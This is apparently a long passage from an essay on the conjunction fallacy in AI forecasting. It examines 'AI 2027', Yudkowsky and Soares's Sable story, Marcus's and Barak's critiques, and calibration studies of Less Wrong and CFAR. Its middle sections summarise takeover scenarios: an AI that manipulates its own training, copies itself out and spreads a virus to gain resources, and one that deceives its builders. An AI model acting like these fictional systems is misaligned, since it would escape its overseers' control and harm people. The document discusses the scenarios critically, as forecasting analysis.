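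They objected that AI depends on so many variables that a forecaster would need a great many scenarios to cover the possibilities, yet the best-known futurists offered only one. They also cited Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper as evidence that even experts trust a specific scenario too much when it is easy to picture. They thought policymakers who do this neglect the broad category of "everything else".

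Users of the application drew a curve for each of several beliefs, including how long computer chips would keep improving at their usual rate and how much computation it takes to model a brain. They also estimated the chance of a nuclear war or other disaster that would interrupt research, with a list of experts' views beside the question. The program then combined the answers. If two users disagreed about AI, they could look for the belief that caused the disagreement.

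Many users found that they had given less than half of their total probability to the future they had thought of as the main one. For example, someone who gives 70% to the expected answer on each of five independent questions gives only 17% to all five being correct.

But the program could only combine the causes that Rayhawk and colleagues had included when they fixed the model's structure in advance. They called the model an early trial with many simplifications. If they had left out an important cause, the program would not alert a user to it, even if the user drew every curve perfectly.

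*Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited people to spend two days writing future histories and looking for flaws in each other's. They might ask, for example, whether the US government would really do nothing at a given point in the story. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that his first well-known scenario probably grew out of such a workshop.

That scenario was *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo posted in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. Each year was conditional on the ones before, as in the chain rule of probability. He observed that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events don't unfold toward a chosen ending. He also admitted that he had to "make a bunch of stuff up" and expected the world to diverge from his story quickly.

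The story's predictions were still fairly accurate. It was written more than a year before ChatGPT, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say it correctly predicted that AIs would reason step by step and run for longer before answering, that the US would limit chip exports, and that training runs would cost $100 million. But AI learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy well sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and his entry for 2024 wrongly refers to "Harris' election".

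The wrong detail about Harris is enough to make the whole story false, since a conjunction is true only if every part of it is. But nothing important about AI in the story depended on who won the election, so the mistake did readers very little harm.

A note that Kokotajlo added later is more worrying. His unfinished draft for 2027 included an AI takeover, and he thought the published part already pointed that way. Yet he believed many readers who expected AGI to take more than 20 years had found the story about right. If so, they accepted five years of invented detail while rejecting a much simpler claim that he thought followed from it, that AGI was less than 20 years away.

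The same note mentioned Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around the sun, which he thought AI might start building by 2028 or 2029. Several commenters then argued at length about whether dismantling Mercury to build one would violate the second law of thermodynamics, although an AI takeover doesn't require dismantling the planet.

### A most likely story that is still unlikely

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as their "best guess" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". They also call it one of many possible futures, and compare the task to predicting how a third world war would go if it started in 2027. They thought it was worth trying because writing out the whole picture makes people notice questions they had missed, and because concrete predictions let others check later who was right.

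They also wanted to prompt debate. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to be more engaging, hoped that people would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own scenarios. Lunt quotes this remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and responds with different predictions. The team also planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked whether the team really expected things to move this fast and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians had been somewhat later.

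A forecaster can hold both views without contradiction. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each independently has an 80% chance of happening on time and a 20% chance of happening late. That makes 1,024 possible stories.

| Steps that are late | Number of stories | Chance of each story | Chance of any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| One | 10 | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| Two | 45 | 0.7% | 30.2% |
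| Three or more | 968 | 0.2% or less | 32.2% |

The story without delays is the most likely one, four times as likely as any particular story with one delay. Yet there is an 89% chance that at least one event will be late. If each delay adds six months, events will on average finish a year later than in that story.

Real history is full of surprises, so an author who keeps choosing the most plausible next event will tend to write a story that runs too smoothly. Adding a war or a stock market crash would make the story more like real history, but under the conjunction rule any particular surprise would also make it less likely.

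Having two endings helps AI 2027 only a little. The team first wrote the ending in which the race continues, then added a more hopeful one in which people slow down. Both start from roughly the same premises, so if OpenBrain's early progress is unrealistic, both endings are less plausible.

### Sable, and predicting the end of a chess game

In 2007, Yudkowsky objected to people reasoning from *The Terminator*. In 2025, he published his own takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Soares. The computer scientist Boaz Barak summarizes the plot in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* An AI called Sable comes to want to escape. It manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire and copies itself out of the company's computers. It then creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. It uses these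 to become more intelligent, and its robots or nanotechnology eventually make Earth uninhabitable for humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this scenario to illustrate how such a disaster could happen, and don't expect events to follow it. They distinguish between predicting an endpoint and predicting the path to it. Anyone can predict that a beginner will lose at chess to a top computer program without knowing a single move. Similarly, they say they can predict that humanity would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would happen.

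By the conjunction rule, "humanity loses" is at least as likely as "humanity loses to an AI that spreads a virus". Showing that the virus wouldn't work therefore refutes the story but not the book's thesis.

But the thesis then needs support from outside the story. We know that the chess program will win because it has beaten so many people and because its goal conflicts with its opponent's. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete against humanity. Sable's story, like nearly every other path to the same end, requires a superintelligence that is strong enough to defeat us and whose goals conflict with ours. Finding the virus convincing gives a reader no evidence about either condition.

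### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

*AI 2027* reached a much larger audience than most futurism, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wished people weren't taking the scenario so seriously. It reminded him of the Linda problem, and he thought it relied on narrative technique where it should have relied on forecasting.

Marcus's best evidence is that AI 2027 describes what the president is worried about but includes very little about how anyone gets from one Agent to the next. In the story, Agent-2 improves because data centers full of copies produce artificial training data day and night. Marcus replied that this works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to do it for questions like the effect of a 30% tariff on the world economy. He complained that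 when the technical path gets difficult, the story moves to a briefing at the White House. Vivid details about the meeting may make a reader more confident in the technical progress the story predicts.

Marcus then estimated the story's probability. He supposed that it needed eight independent things to happen, such as making AI agents reliable, and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. The chance of all eight is 0.05 to the eighth power, or about 4 in 100 billion, which he said was much lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

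This calculation has the same weaknesses as Silver's six stages, in a more extreme form. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress is fast enough to give each of the eight a 50% chance, and that otherwise none of them can happen. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of all eight is now about 1 in 2,560, ten million times higher than Marcus's figure.

One in 2,560 is still very small, so Marcus was right that nobody should expect the story to come true as written. But this doesn't mean that an AI takeover is nearly impossible. Marcus himself says that if one of the eight doesn't arrive on time, the rest of the timeline shifts later, and he couldn't promise that AGI wouldn't arrive within ten years. His multiplication excludes many futures in which similar events happen later or in another order.

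He also had a practical objection that doesn't depend on probabilities. He thought stories like this speed up the race they are meant to slow down, because they frighten hawks in Washington and Beijing and help AI companies raise money.

Kokotajlo had answered one kind of critic in advance. In 2021 he wrote that anyone who held his story's errors against him should produce their own equally detailed story from that year. If it was more accurate, he would "bow deeply in respect". Requiring equal detail makes the comparison fair, since a more detailed scenario has more chances to be wrong. But a critic like Marcus doesn't need a rival story, because "Reliable agents will take longer than that" is a complete forecast that can be judged on its own.

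The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also defended particular details. Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the group underestimated China's chances of catching up and the public's likely anger about AIs that can hack on their own. The group stood by its prediction that the public would respond only mildly to AI hackers, and promised a post making the case about China. So the group meant at least some of the details as forecasts.

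### Four things to do with a scenario

Whether a detailed scenario involves a fallacy depends on how people use it. The conjunction rule counts directly against treating it as a literal forecast and expecting the whole story to happen. Anyone who gives a higher probability to the takeover in *AI 2027* than to a takeover by any AI, at any date, has made the same mistake as the people who thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

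A scenario can also be one sample from the many ways things might go. Any particular hand of 13 playing cards has about a 1 in 635 billion chance of being dealt, but looking at one still gives a beginner some idea of what a hand is like. Every complete history of the next ten years is wildly improbable, including the one that will happen, so a sample isn't flawed just because it is improbable. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues didn't draw their scenario at random. They tried to pick the most plausible development at each step. A single scenario also can't show how much the possible futures vary, which The Uncertain Future was built to do.

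Writing a scenario can test whether a view is consistent. Someone might believe both that AIs will soon do nearly all office work and that politics will barely change, and notice the conflict only when trying to write the news for 2031. Kokotajlo quotes Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a year-by-year path to an intelligence explosion because he couldn't write a plausible one himself "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff". The conjunction rule is not an objection to this use, because a scenario only has to be *possible* to show that a view is consistent.

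Passing is weak evidence, though, because a competent novelist can write a consistent story about something that will never happen. Failing may not prove much either. Kokotajlo writes that he several times kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

The last use of a scenario is to find causes that nobody had considered. This doesn't violate the conjunction rule if readers who learn of a new route to an outcome raise their estimate for the outcome as a whole. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and got feedback from more than 100 people. Players in these exercises can make moves that someone writing a story alone would never have thought of.

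People go wrong when they confuse one use of a scenario with another. An author may write a scenario as a sample, and a reader may remember it as a forecast. *AI 2027* makes this confusion easier by presenting one story as both a best guess and one possibility among many, and by putting a year in its title.

### What imagining a story does to the odds

Imagining scenarios can distort people's probability estimates even when they know it is an exercise. In a study described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists on Canada work through scenarios of the country's future, including ones in which Quebec broke away. Afterward they gave higher probabilities to the futures they had imagined, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

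The experts who thought most flexibly were better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research, but this exercise inflated their estimates the most. They could see how almost any of the stories might come true, and they raised the odds of one without lowering the others.

Suppose exactly one of four futures must happen, and an expert starts by giving each a 25% chance. After imagining all four in detail, the expert gives each 40%. These add up to 160%, which is impossible, and dividing each by 1.6 brings it back to 25%. The Uncertain Future prevented this mistake by requiring every curve to add up to 100%.

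*AI 2027* may make a reader think a fast takeover is more likely without making their probabilities inconsistent. If the reader starts with four possible futures at 25% each, then raises a fast takeover to 40% and cuts the other three to 20% each, the total is still 100%. But the only future that gained is the one described well. Reading an equally detailed story about slow progress would be a better check than adding up the numbers.

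Tetlock's result doesn't prove that scenarios always mislead, because some increase in the experts' estimates could have been reasonable if they had never considered how Quebec might leave. But nothing they learned could justify probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

### How the details have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first part of the story with what had happened and found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, AI agents that could order a meal or book a trip existed but struggled to attract users, while coding agents were catching on quickly.

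The measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed, so that a year in the story took about 18 months in reality. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%. Some of the results were:

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading AI company | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
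| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June | October (OpenAI) |

The SWE-bench forecast was badly wrong. The best score started at 72% and improved only about a fifth as much as predicted. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was almost exactly on schedule compared with a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but a third too slow compared with the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

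They were grading their own work, so they had a reason to be lenient. But they chose a headline figure lower than the 75% average over individual predictions, because they thought the lower figure was the better measure. They also published the full list.

Grading a scenario this way gives credit for each detail separately. Judged as a single conjunction, *AI 2027* was already false by the summer of 2025, because it included a score of 85% on SWE-bench that nobody had reached. A story with 99 of 100 details right and a story with every detail wrong would both count as false, so judging the whole conjunction isn't much use for comparing forecasters.

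Todd found that readers of AI company leaders' forecasts would have done well to assume that anything promised in six months would take six to 18 months. By comparison, progress ran at 65% to 75% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, so six months of the scenario took eight or nine months.

The team's forecasts moved away from the scenario's timeline and then back toward it. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028. The update defined full automation of coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

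Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from these estimates that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

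All of them now thought an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Marcus wrote that if AI agents great at AI research didn't arrive by the end of 2025, everything after that would move back. They did arrive late, since Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI's contribution to research was behind pace at that point. But less than a year later it was ahead, which is awkward for Marcus's argument because he assumed that later steps couldn't speed up to make up for a late one.

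Less than three months before this result, the AI Futures Project had published probability distributions from a mathematical model, and even the most aggressive version put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4%. The story written in 2025 was closer. This shows that replacing a story with a distribution doesn't guarantee a better forecast if the distribution is too narrow. One result can't show that stories are better than models, because events with a 4% chance sometimes happen.

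METR's estimate covers one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Neither the estimate nor the earlier grades test the later part of the story, in which Agent-4 deceives the people who built it, and a company's revenue in 2025 is very weak evidence about whether that would happen.

### Several bad futures instead of one

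Barak's July 2026 essay takes a different approach, starting from the assumption that AI has gone very badly and asking what might have happened. He describes five overlapping families of scenarios:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon.
- AI itself escapes human control.
- A small group of people uses AI to take power.
- Authoritarian countries come to dominate democratic ones.
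- Many smaller problems combine into what he calls a "hot mess".

Barak put *AI 2027* and the story of Sable in the second family. He found *AI 2027* "much more realistic" because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a chain of gradually stronger systems inside believable institutions. His reason is about how AI develops, and preferring the story with more steps doesn't violate the conjunction rule, because neither story contains the other.

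The detail also let him say exactly which step he doubted. The failures he had seen in current models were connected to the task, such as exploiting a loophole in the instructions or being too eager to finish. He hadn't seen models pretend to do one task while secretly working toward an unrelated goal, as Agent-4 does. He didn't rule out stronger models doing so, but he expected warning signs first and wanted companies to watch for them throughout training. The Uncertain Future's designers had hoped that splitting up beliefs would help people find their disagreements in this way, and here a detailed story did so.

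Barak guesses that if AI does go badly, it will be through a "hot mess". This scenario is partly a catch-all for whatever the other four scenarios leave out, which gives it an advantage over any single story. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved had intended to become a four-year global conflict.

He then illustrates the idea with a story of his own. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the construction of data centers. Terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government reserves the newest models for national security and for the companies' own research. China starts a secret program. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

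That is a long chain of events, but Barak presents it only as a rough outline of one way a hot mess could end in disaster. Readers are less likely to mistake it for a forecast because it comes after four other families of failure. He doesn't give a probability for each family, and because the families overlap, their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. For example, a future in which a secret arms race produced an AI that escaped its makers would belong to at least two families.

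## How was the lesson taught, and did it improve anyone's calibration?

The closing lines of *Burdensome Details* come from *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 in the style of a martial arts manual. The seventh virtue is simplicity. Yudkowsky writes that each detail in a huge belief is "another chance for the belief to be wrong". He gives the same warning about plans and about machines, where he says the most reliable gear is the one the engineer leaves out.

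Two of the other virtues limit how far a reader should take this. Under precision, Yudkowsky compares someone who says a quantity is between 1 and 100 with someone who says it is between 40 and 50. If it turns out to be 42, both were right, but the second person made a more useful and riskier claim. By the conjunction rule, the narrower claim can't be more probable, but Yudkowsky still values it more, so he wasn't telling people to be vague.

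In describing the virtue of evenness, Yudkowsky warns that people who look for flaws only in arguments they dislike become "that much stupider" with every flaw they learn to detect. This could easily happen to someone who has just learned about the conjunction fallacy, because every forecast has details that can be counted against it. In the long argument over AI risk, each side multiplied the probabilities of the steps in the other's case, which suggests that the warning was needed.

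Yudkowsky also taught the lesson in a talk, "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. He listed the conjunction fallacy among the reasons people misjudge the risk of extinction, and ended by asking why the nation spends millions on football and so little on threats to its existence.

A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought the fallacy was "a ridiculous example". The reporter wrote that plausible doesn't mean probable, and that people are right to believe a story more readily when they hear why it happened, because effects have causes. The first point resembles Hertwig and Gigerenzer's finding about what people take "probable" to mean. The second doesn't make the wrong answer right, because an event together with its cause is no more likely than the event alone. But the reporter found Wikipedia's explanation much more sensible and complained that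 Yudkowsky was condescending, so his talk may have been part of the problem.

### The Sequences as a course

In 2011, Less Wrong's members began rereading the Sequences together, one post a day. Anyone could put up the next day's post, with a summary from the site's wiki and a place for discussion. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Burdensome Details* says that each added detail must feel as though it drives the claim's probability "down towards zero". The wiki's entry, *Conjunction Fallacy*, says that a claim with additional details "will be less probable".

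Both are stronger than the mathematics supports, because a detail that is nearly certain given the rest of the story barely lowers the story's probability. People who learned only the short version knew that adding a detail lowers the probability but not by how much, and a staged estimate depends on the amount.

In 2015, MIRI published the Sequences as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (*Rationality: A-Z* for short). *Burdensome Details* is in the opening sequence, "Predictably Wrong", between an essay on judging risks by how easily examples come to mind and one on why plans overrun. The book leaves out both companion posts, *Conjunction Fallacy* and *Conjunction Controversy*, so its readers get the advice without Yudkowsky's longer defense of the psychology behind it.

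The essay has also been far more popular on the site than its companions, with 267 points on the wiki's list of related posts, compared with 62 for *Conjunction Controversy* and 56 for *Conjunction Fallacy*. Votes and citations can show that people liked an essay or found it useful in an argument, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions.

In the 2023 Less Wrong survey, 38% of respondents said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which include the lesson, but people who answer a long survey about a website are probably its keener readers.

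### Plans with fifteen steps

One reader told Yudkowsky that the essay had changed how they thought about plans. A plan with fifteen steps sounds thorough, but each step can go wrong. The reader wrote that if you invite fifteen friends to brunch, some will be late and some won't come.

If 15 friends travel independently and each has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them will be on time is about 21%. The chance is higher if the main cause of lateness is heavy rain that delays everyone at once.

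Adding a step can also make a plan safer. If one step has an 80% chance of working, and a backup would work in half the cases where it fails, the chance of getting past that point rises to 90%. The backup makes the plan longer, but it only has to work if the first step fails. Before cutting a step, a planner should ask what would happen without it.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that has run workshops since 2012, teaches an exercise for finding the weak points in a plan. It's called Murphyjitsu, after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. For the brunch, it would go like this:

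1. Choose a goal, such as getting all 15 friends to the table by eleven.
2. Write down the plan as specific actions, starting with the next one.
3. Imagine that the day has passed and only six people came. Notice how surprised you are.
4. If you aren't very surprised, tell the story of what went wrong. Perhaps half of them forgot.
5. Change the plan to prevent that, for example by sending everyone a message the night before.
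6. Imagine failure again, and repeat until it would truly shock you.

The exercise counters the habit of imagining only the version of a plan in which everything works. But the story in the fourth step is another vivid scenario, so a planner may guard against the failure that makes the best story and miss duller ones, as the officials Schneier described did with movie plots. Repeating the exercise helps with this. The exercise also tends to add precautions to a plan when inviting fewer people might be better.

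### What happens at a workshop

CFAR held its first mainline workshop in over three years in November 2025 and scheduled another near Austin for January 2026. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, by someone who attended in Austin, describes four days on a ranch with about six hours of classes a day. Each class had one instructor and six to ten students. The best ones began with about 20 minutes of practical examples, and then students worked in pairs with a worksheet for about 40 minutes.

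One class was on question substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one, as Tversky and Kahneman saw people do in the Linda problem. The attendee discovered that they had been answering questions about other people's happiness by imagining how happy they themselves would be.

The attendee's clearest practical gain was saving at least 20 hours on a research project through conversations with instructors, though the attendee admitted that such advice could probably have been found elsewhere. One instructor was doubtful about taking people from none of CFAR's 19 skills to all of them, and more hopeful about finding people who had 17 and teaching them the last two. If CFAR finds such people, its alumni will reason well even if the workshop teaches them very little.

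### How to check an 80% claim

Four days isn't long enough to find out whether somebody is well calibrated, which takes many scored answers. People in the community practice with credence games and prediction logs. In a credence game, the player picks one of two answers to a trivia question and states a confidence between 50% and 99%. CFAR's version uses a logarithmic score:

points = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer)

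| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 68 | −132 |
| 99% | 99 | −564 |

A player who is right 80% of the time gains an average of about 28 points per question by claiming 80% confidence, but loses an average of about 34 by claiming 99%.

Prediction logs do the same for personal forecasts. Websites such as PredictionBook and Fatebook let people record a claim with a probability, then mark it true or false once the answer is known. Suppose someone logs 50 claims at 80% and only 35 of them, or 70%, come true. That suggests overconfidence, though a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly or worse about 6% of the time by chance. If 350 out of 500 came true, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

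The Brier score, where lower is better, is less helpful for this purpose because it mixes calibration with knowledge.

| Forecast for each of 50 claims | Number that came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 35 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.16 |

Lowering the forecast to 70% corrects the overconfidence completely but improves the Brier score by only 0.01. Knowing enough to get five more claims right improves it by 0.06. A person's Brier score may therefore improve simply because they have learned more about the subject.

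### What the Less Wrong surveys found

Less Wrong's yearly surveys have often included questions that test readers' reasoning. In 2012, about 1,100 people answered questions adapted from research on biases. One was a puzzle: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there isn't enough information to tell.

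Another question was which of two hospitals, one with 45 births a day and the other with 15, would have more days on which over 60% of the babies were girls. The answer is the smaller one, because small samples vary more. The table gives the share of correct answers in the original studies and among the survey respondents with the weakest and strongest ties to Less Wrong.

| Question | Original study | Weakest ties | Strongest ties |
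|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, Anne and George | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| The two hospitals | 22% | 75% | 93% |

Adjusting for scores on intelligence and college entrance tests barely shrank the gaps between the two groups of respondents. Strong ties made no difference on a third question, about the height of the tallest redwood. Respondents' guesses shifted toward a random number they had just seen, although less than in earlier studies.

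This is a good result for Less Wrong, but reading the site may not have caused it. People who enjoy such puzzles are more likely to join and to keep reading, and some respondents may have seen the questions before. None of the questions was about the conjunction fallacy, partly because the survey's designer preferred biases that Less Wrong hadn't already discussed in detail.

The 2012 survey had only one calibration question. A reader of *2012 survey results* objected that one question can't measure calibration, however many people answer it. Everyone will seem overconfident if the question is harder than it looks, and underconfident if it is easier.

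The 2023 survey had the same problem. Respondents guessed the weight of the Mars rover Opportunity and, on average, gave themselves a 22% chance of being within 10% of the answer, but only about 12% were. The rover weighs 185 kilograms, but the whole spacecraft weighed 1,063 at launch, so anyone who remembered the second figure as the rover's weight would have been confident in a wrong answer.

The best calibration data come from 2014, when the survey had ten trivia questions on subjects such as the densest planet and the largest bone. The 1,141 people who gave usable answers expected to get an average of 4.79 right and got 4.40.

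| Group | Expected | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.79 | 4.40 | 0.39 |
| Had read the Sequences | 4.69 | 4.46 | 0.23 |
| Had attended a CFAR workshop | 4.42 | 4.27 | 0.15 |
| High test scores | 5.14 | 4.99 | 0.15 |

CFAR's alumni knew slightly less than the average respondent but had a better idea of how much they knew, which is what calibration training should achieve. But there were only 91 alumni, and a difference of a quarter of a question could easily be due to chance. Across the whole sample, people with closer ties to Less Wrong were less overconfident, but the correlation was tiny (−0.085). People with high test scores did as well as the alumni, with or without training.

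The 2024 survey, with 279 respondents, included conjunction fallacy questions, but they weren't a clean test because the wording varied and one respondent noticed something "fishy" about them. The same survey checked for another kind of inconsistency. Four questions asked how people would trade money, IQ points, AI chatbots and Less Wrong against each other, in a loop. The four exchange rates should multiply to one, but respondents did badly at this. They had some excuses; for example, a first gain in IQ may be worth more than a second. Still, people who know a lot about consistency can give inconsistent answers when they fill in a survey quickly.

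### CFAR's study of its alumni

Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared CFAR participants' answers shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who took the first survey, 135 took the second. They reported being happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work.

The biggest improvement was on a scale of good habits for carrying out projects. Two of its four items were about planning specific tasks and anticipating obstacles, which is much of what Murphyjitsu teaches. But people rated their own habits, and Keys warned that a workshop may teach them which answer sounds good. The study also had no control group, so some or all of the improvement may have come from other things that happened to these people that year.

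The accuracy of participants' beliefs was "not a focus" of the study, though it included short tests of calibration and three other kinds of reasoning. It did not test the conjunction fallacy. To keep participants from remembering the questions, CFAR gave each one to half of them before the workshop and to the other half afterward, which left too few answers to detect much. The researchers found no significant bias in calibration even before the workshop, so the workshop had no measurable error to correct.

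On the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, 34% of one half of the participants answered correctly before the workshop, and 43% of the other half did a year later. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a small decline to a gain of about 25 percentage points. The study provides almost no evidence about whether CFAR improves people's probability judgments.

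CFAR had tried to measure reasoning more directly in a small randomized trial in 2012, by interviewing people about intellectual topics and rating how well they thought. It dropped the interviews because the ratings were unreliable and took too much work. A randomized trial is also hard for CFAR to run, because it has to find people who want to attend and then turn some of them away for a year.

The attendee at the Austin workshop was impressed that the rise in work satisfaction was larger than the typical effect of antidepressants. Another reader pointed out that drug trials subtract the improvement in a placebo group, and CFAR's study had no such group. The attendee agreed that the comparison was flawed.

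### Can people unlearn the conjunction fallacy?

A short explanation can help people solve the Linda problem and others like it. *Adieu Bias*, a 2024 study of French speakers, tested brief training on three tasks, including the conjunction fallacy. People gave a quick first answer to each problem and then a considered one. By the end of the session, most of the trained people solved new problems with the same structure, and even their quick answers had improved.

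So people can learn to get such problems right without stopping to correct themselves, which is close to the trained reflex Yudkowsky wanted. But the new problems resembled the ones in the training, and people solved them in the same session. The problems also put the two statements side by side, which a futurist's book doesn't do.

Professional experience isn't enough to prevent the conjunction fallacy. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* describes three surveys of doctors about cases in their own specialties. In one, a baby is coming brow first, and a successful vaginal delivery requires the baby to turn to a better position and the delivery to then go well. Most of the doctors in the surveys judged the whole sequence more likely than at least one of its steps. Obstetricians see the results of their decisions within hours, so regular feedback doesn't necessarily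 teach people how to combine probabilities.

Longer courses have had mixed results. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, researchers randomly assigned 154 Hungarian students to a control group or to one of two versions of a three-hour course. The course covered ten biases, including overconfidence and the tendency to underestimate how long projects take, but not the conjunction fallacy. Students practiced recognizing the same mistake in different stories. When the researchers tested the students again weeks later, the practice had helped only with problems about statistical principles, such as sample size.

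The strongest evidence for training comes from the Good Judgment Project's four years of forecasting tournaments. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a lesson of less than an hour on probability and forecasting, including how to start from the frequency of similar events. The trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. Both groups forecast real events over many months, so the result is better evidence about practical forecasting than results from trivia games. But the lesson combined many pieces of advice, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit, if any, came from being more careful about conjunctions.

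A direct test of Yudkowsky's lesson would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign a few hundred people to read *Burdensome Details* or an unrelated essay of the same length. A month later, half of each group would estimate the chance of an event, and the other half the chance of the same event with a convincing cause attached. If the essay works, the gap between the two estimates should be smaller among its readers. The researchers should also include details that are nearly certain, to see whether readers have learned to judge each detail or just to distrust all of them.

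### From trivia to AI

Even excellent calibration on trivia might not carry over to forecasts about AI. A trivia player gets an answer within seconds and can play hundreds of rounds on similar questions, whereas someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 gets one outcome, decades later.

That outcome may be only weak evidence of whose forecast was better, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Suppose one person gives catastrophe by 2070 a 5% chance and another gives it 50%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the evidence favors the first person by less than two to one, because the first had given that result a 95% chance and the second had given it 50%.

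Forecasters can practice on short-term questions about AI, such as next year's benchmark scores or revenue, but their record is discouraging. According to Todd's review, superforecasters were good at predicting world events but badly underestimated AI's progress, even though both kinds of question were about the near future and had answers anyone could check.
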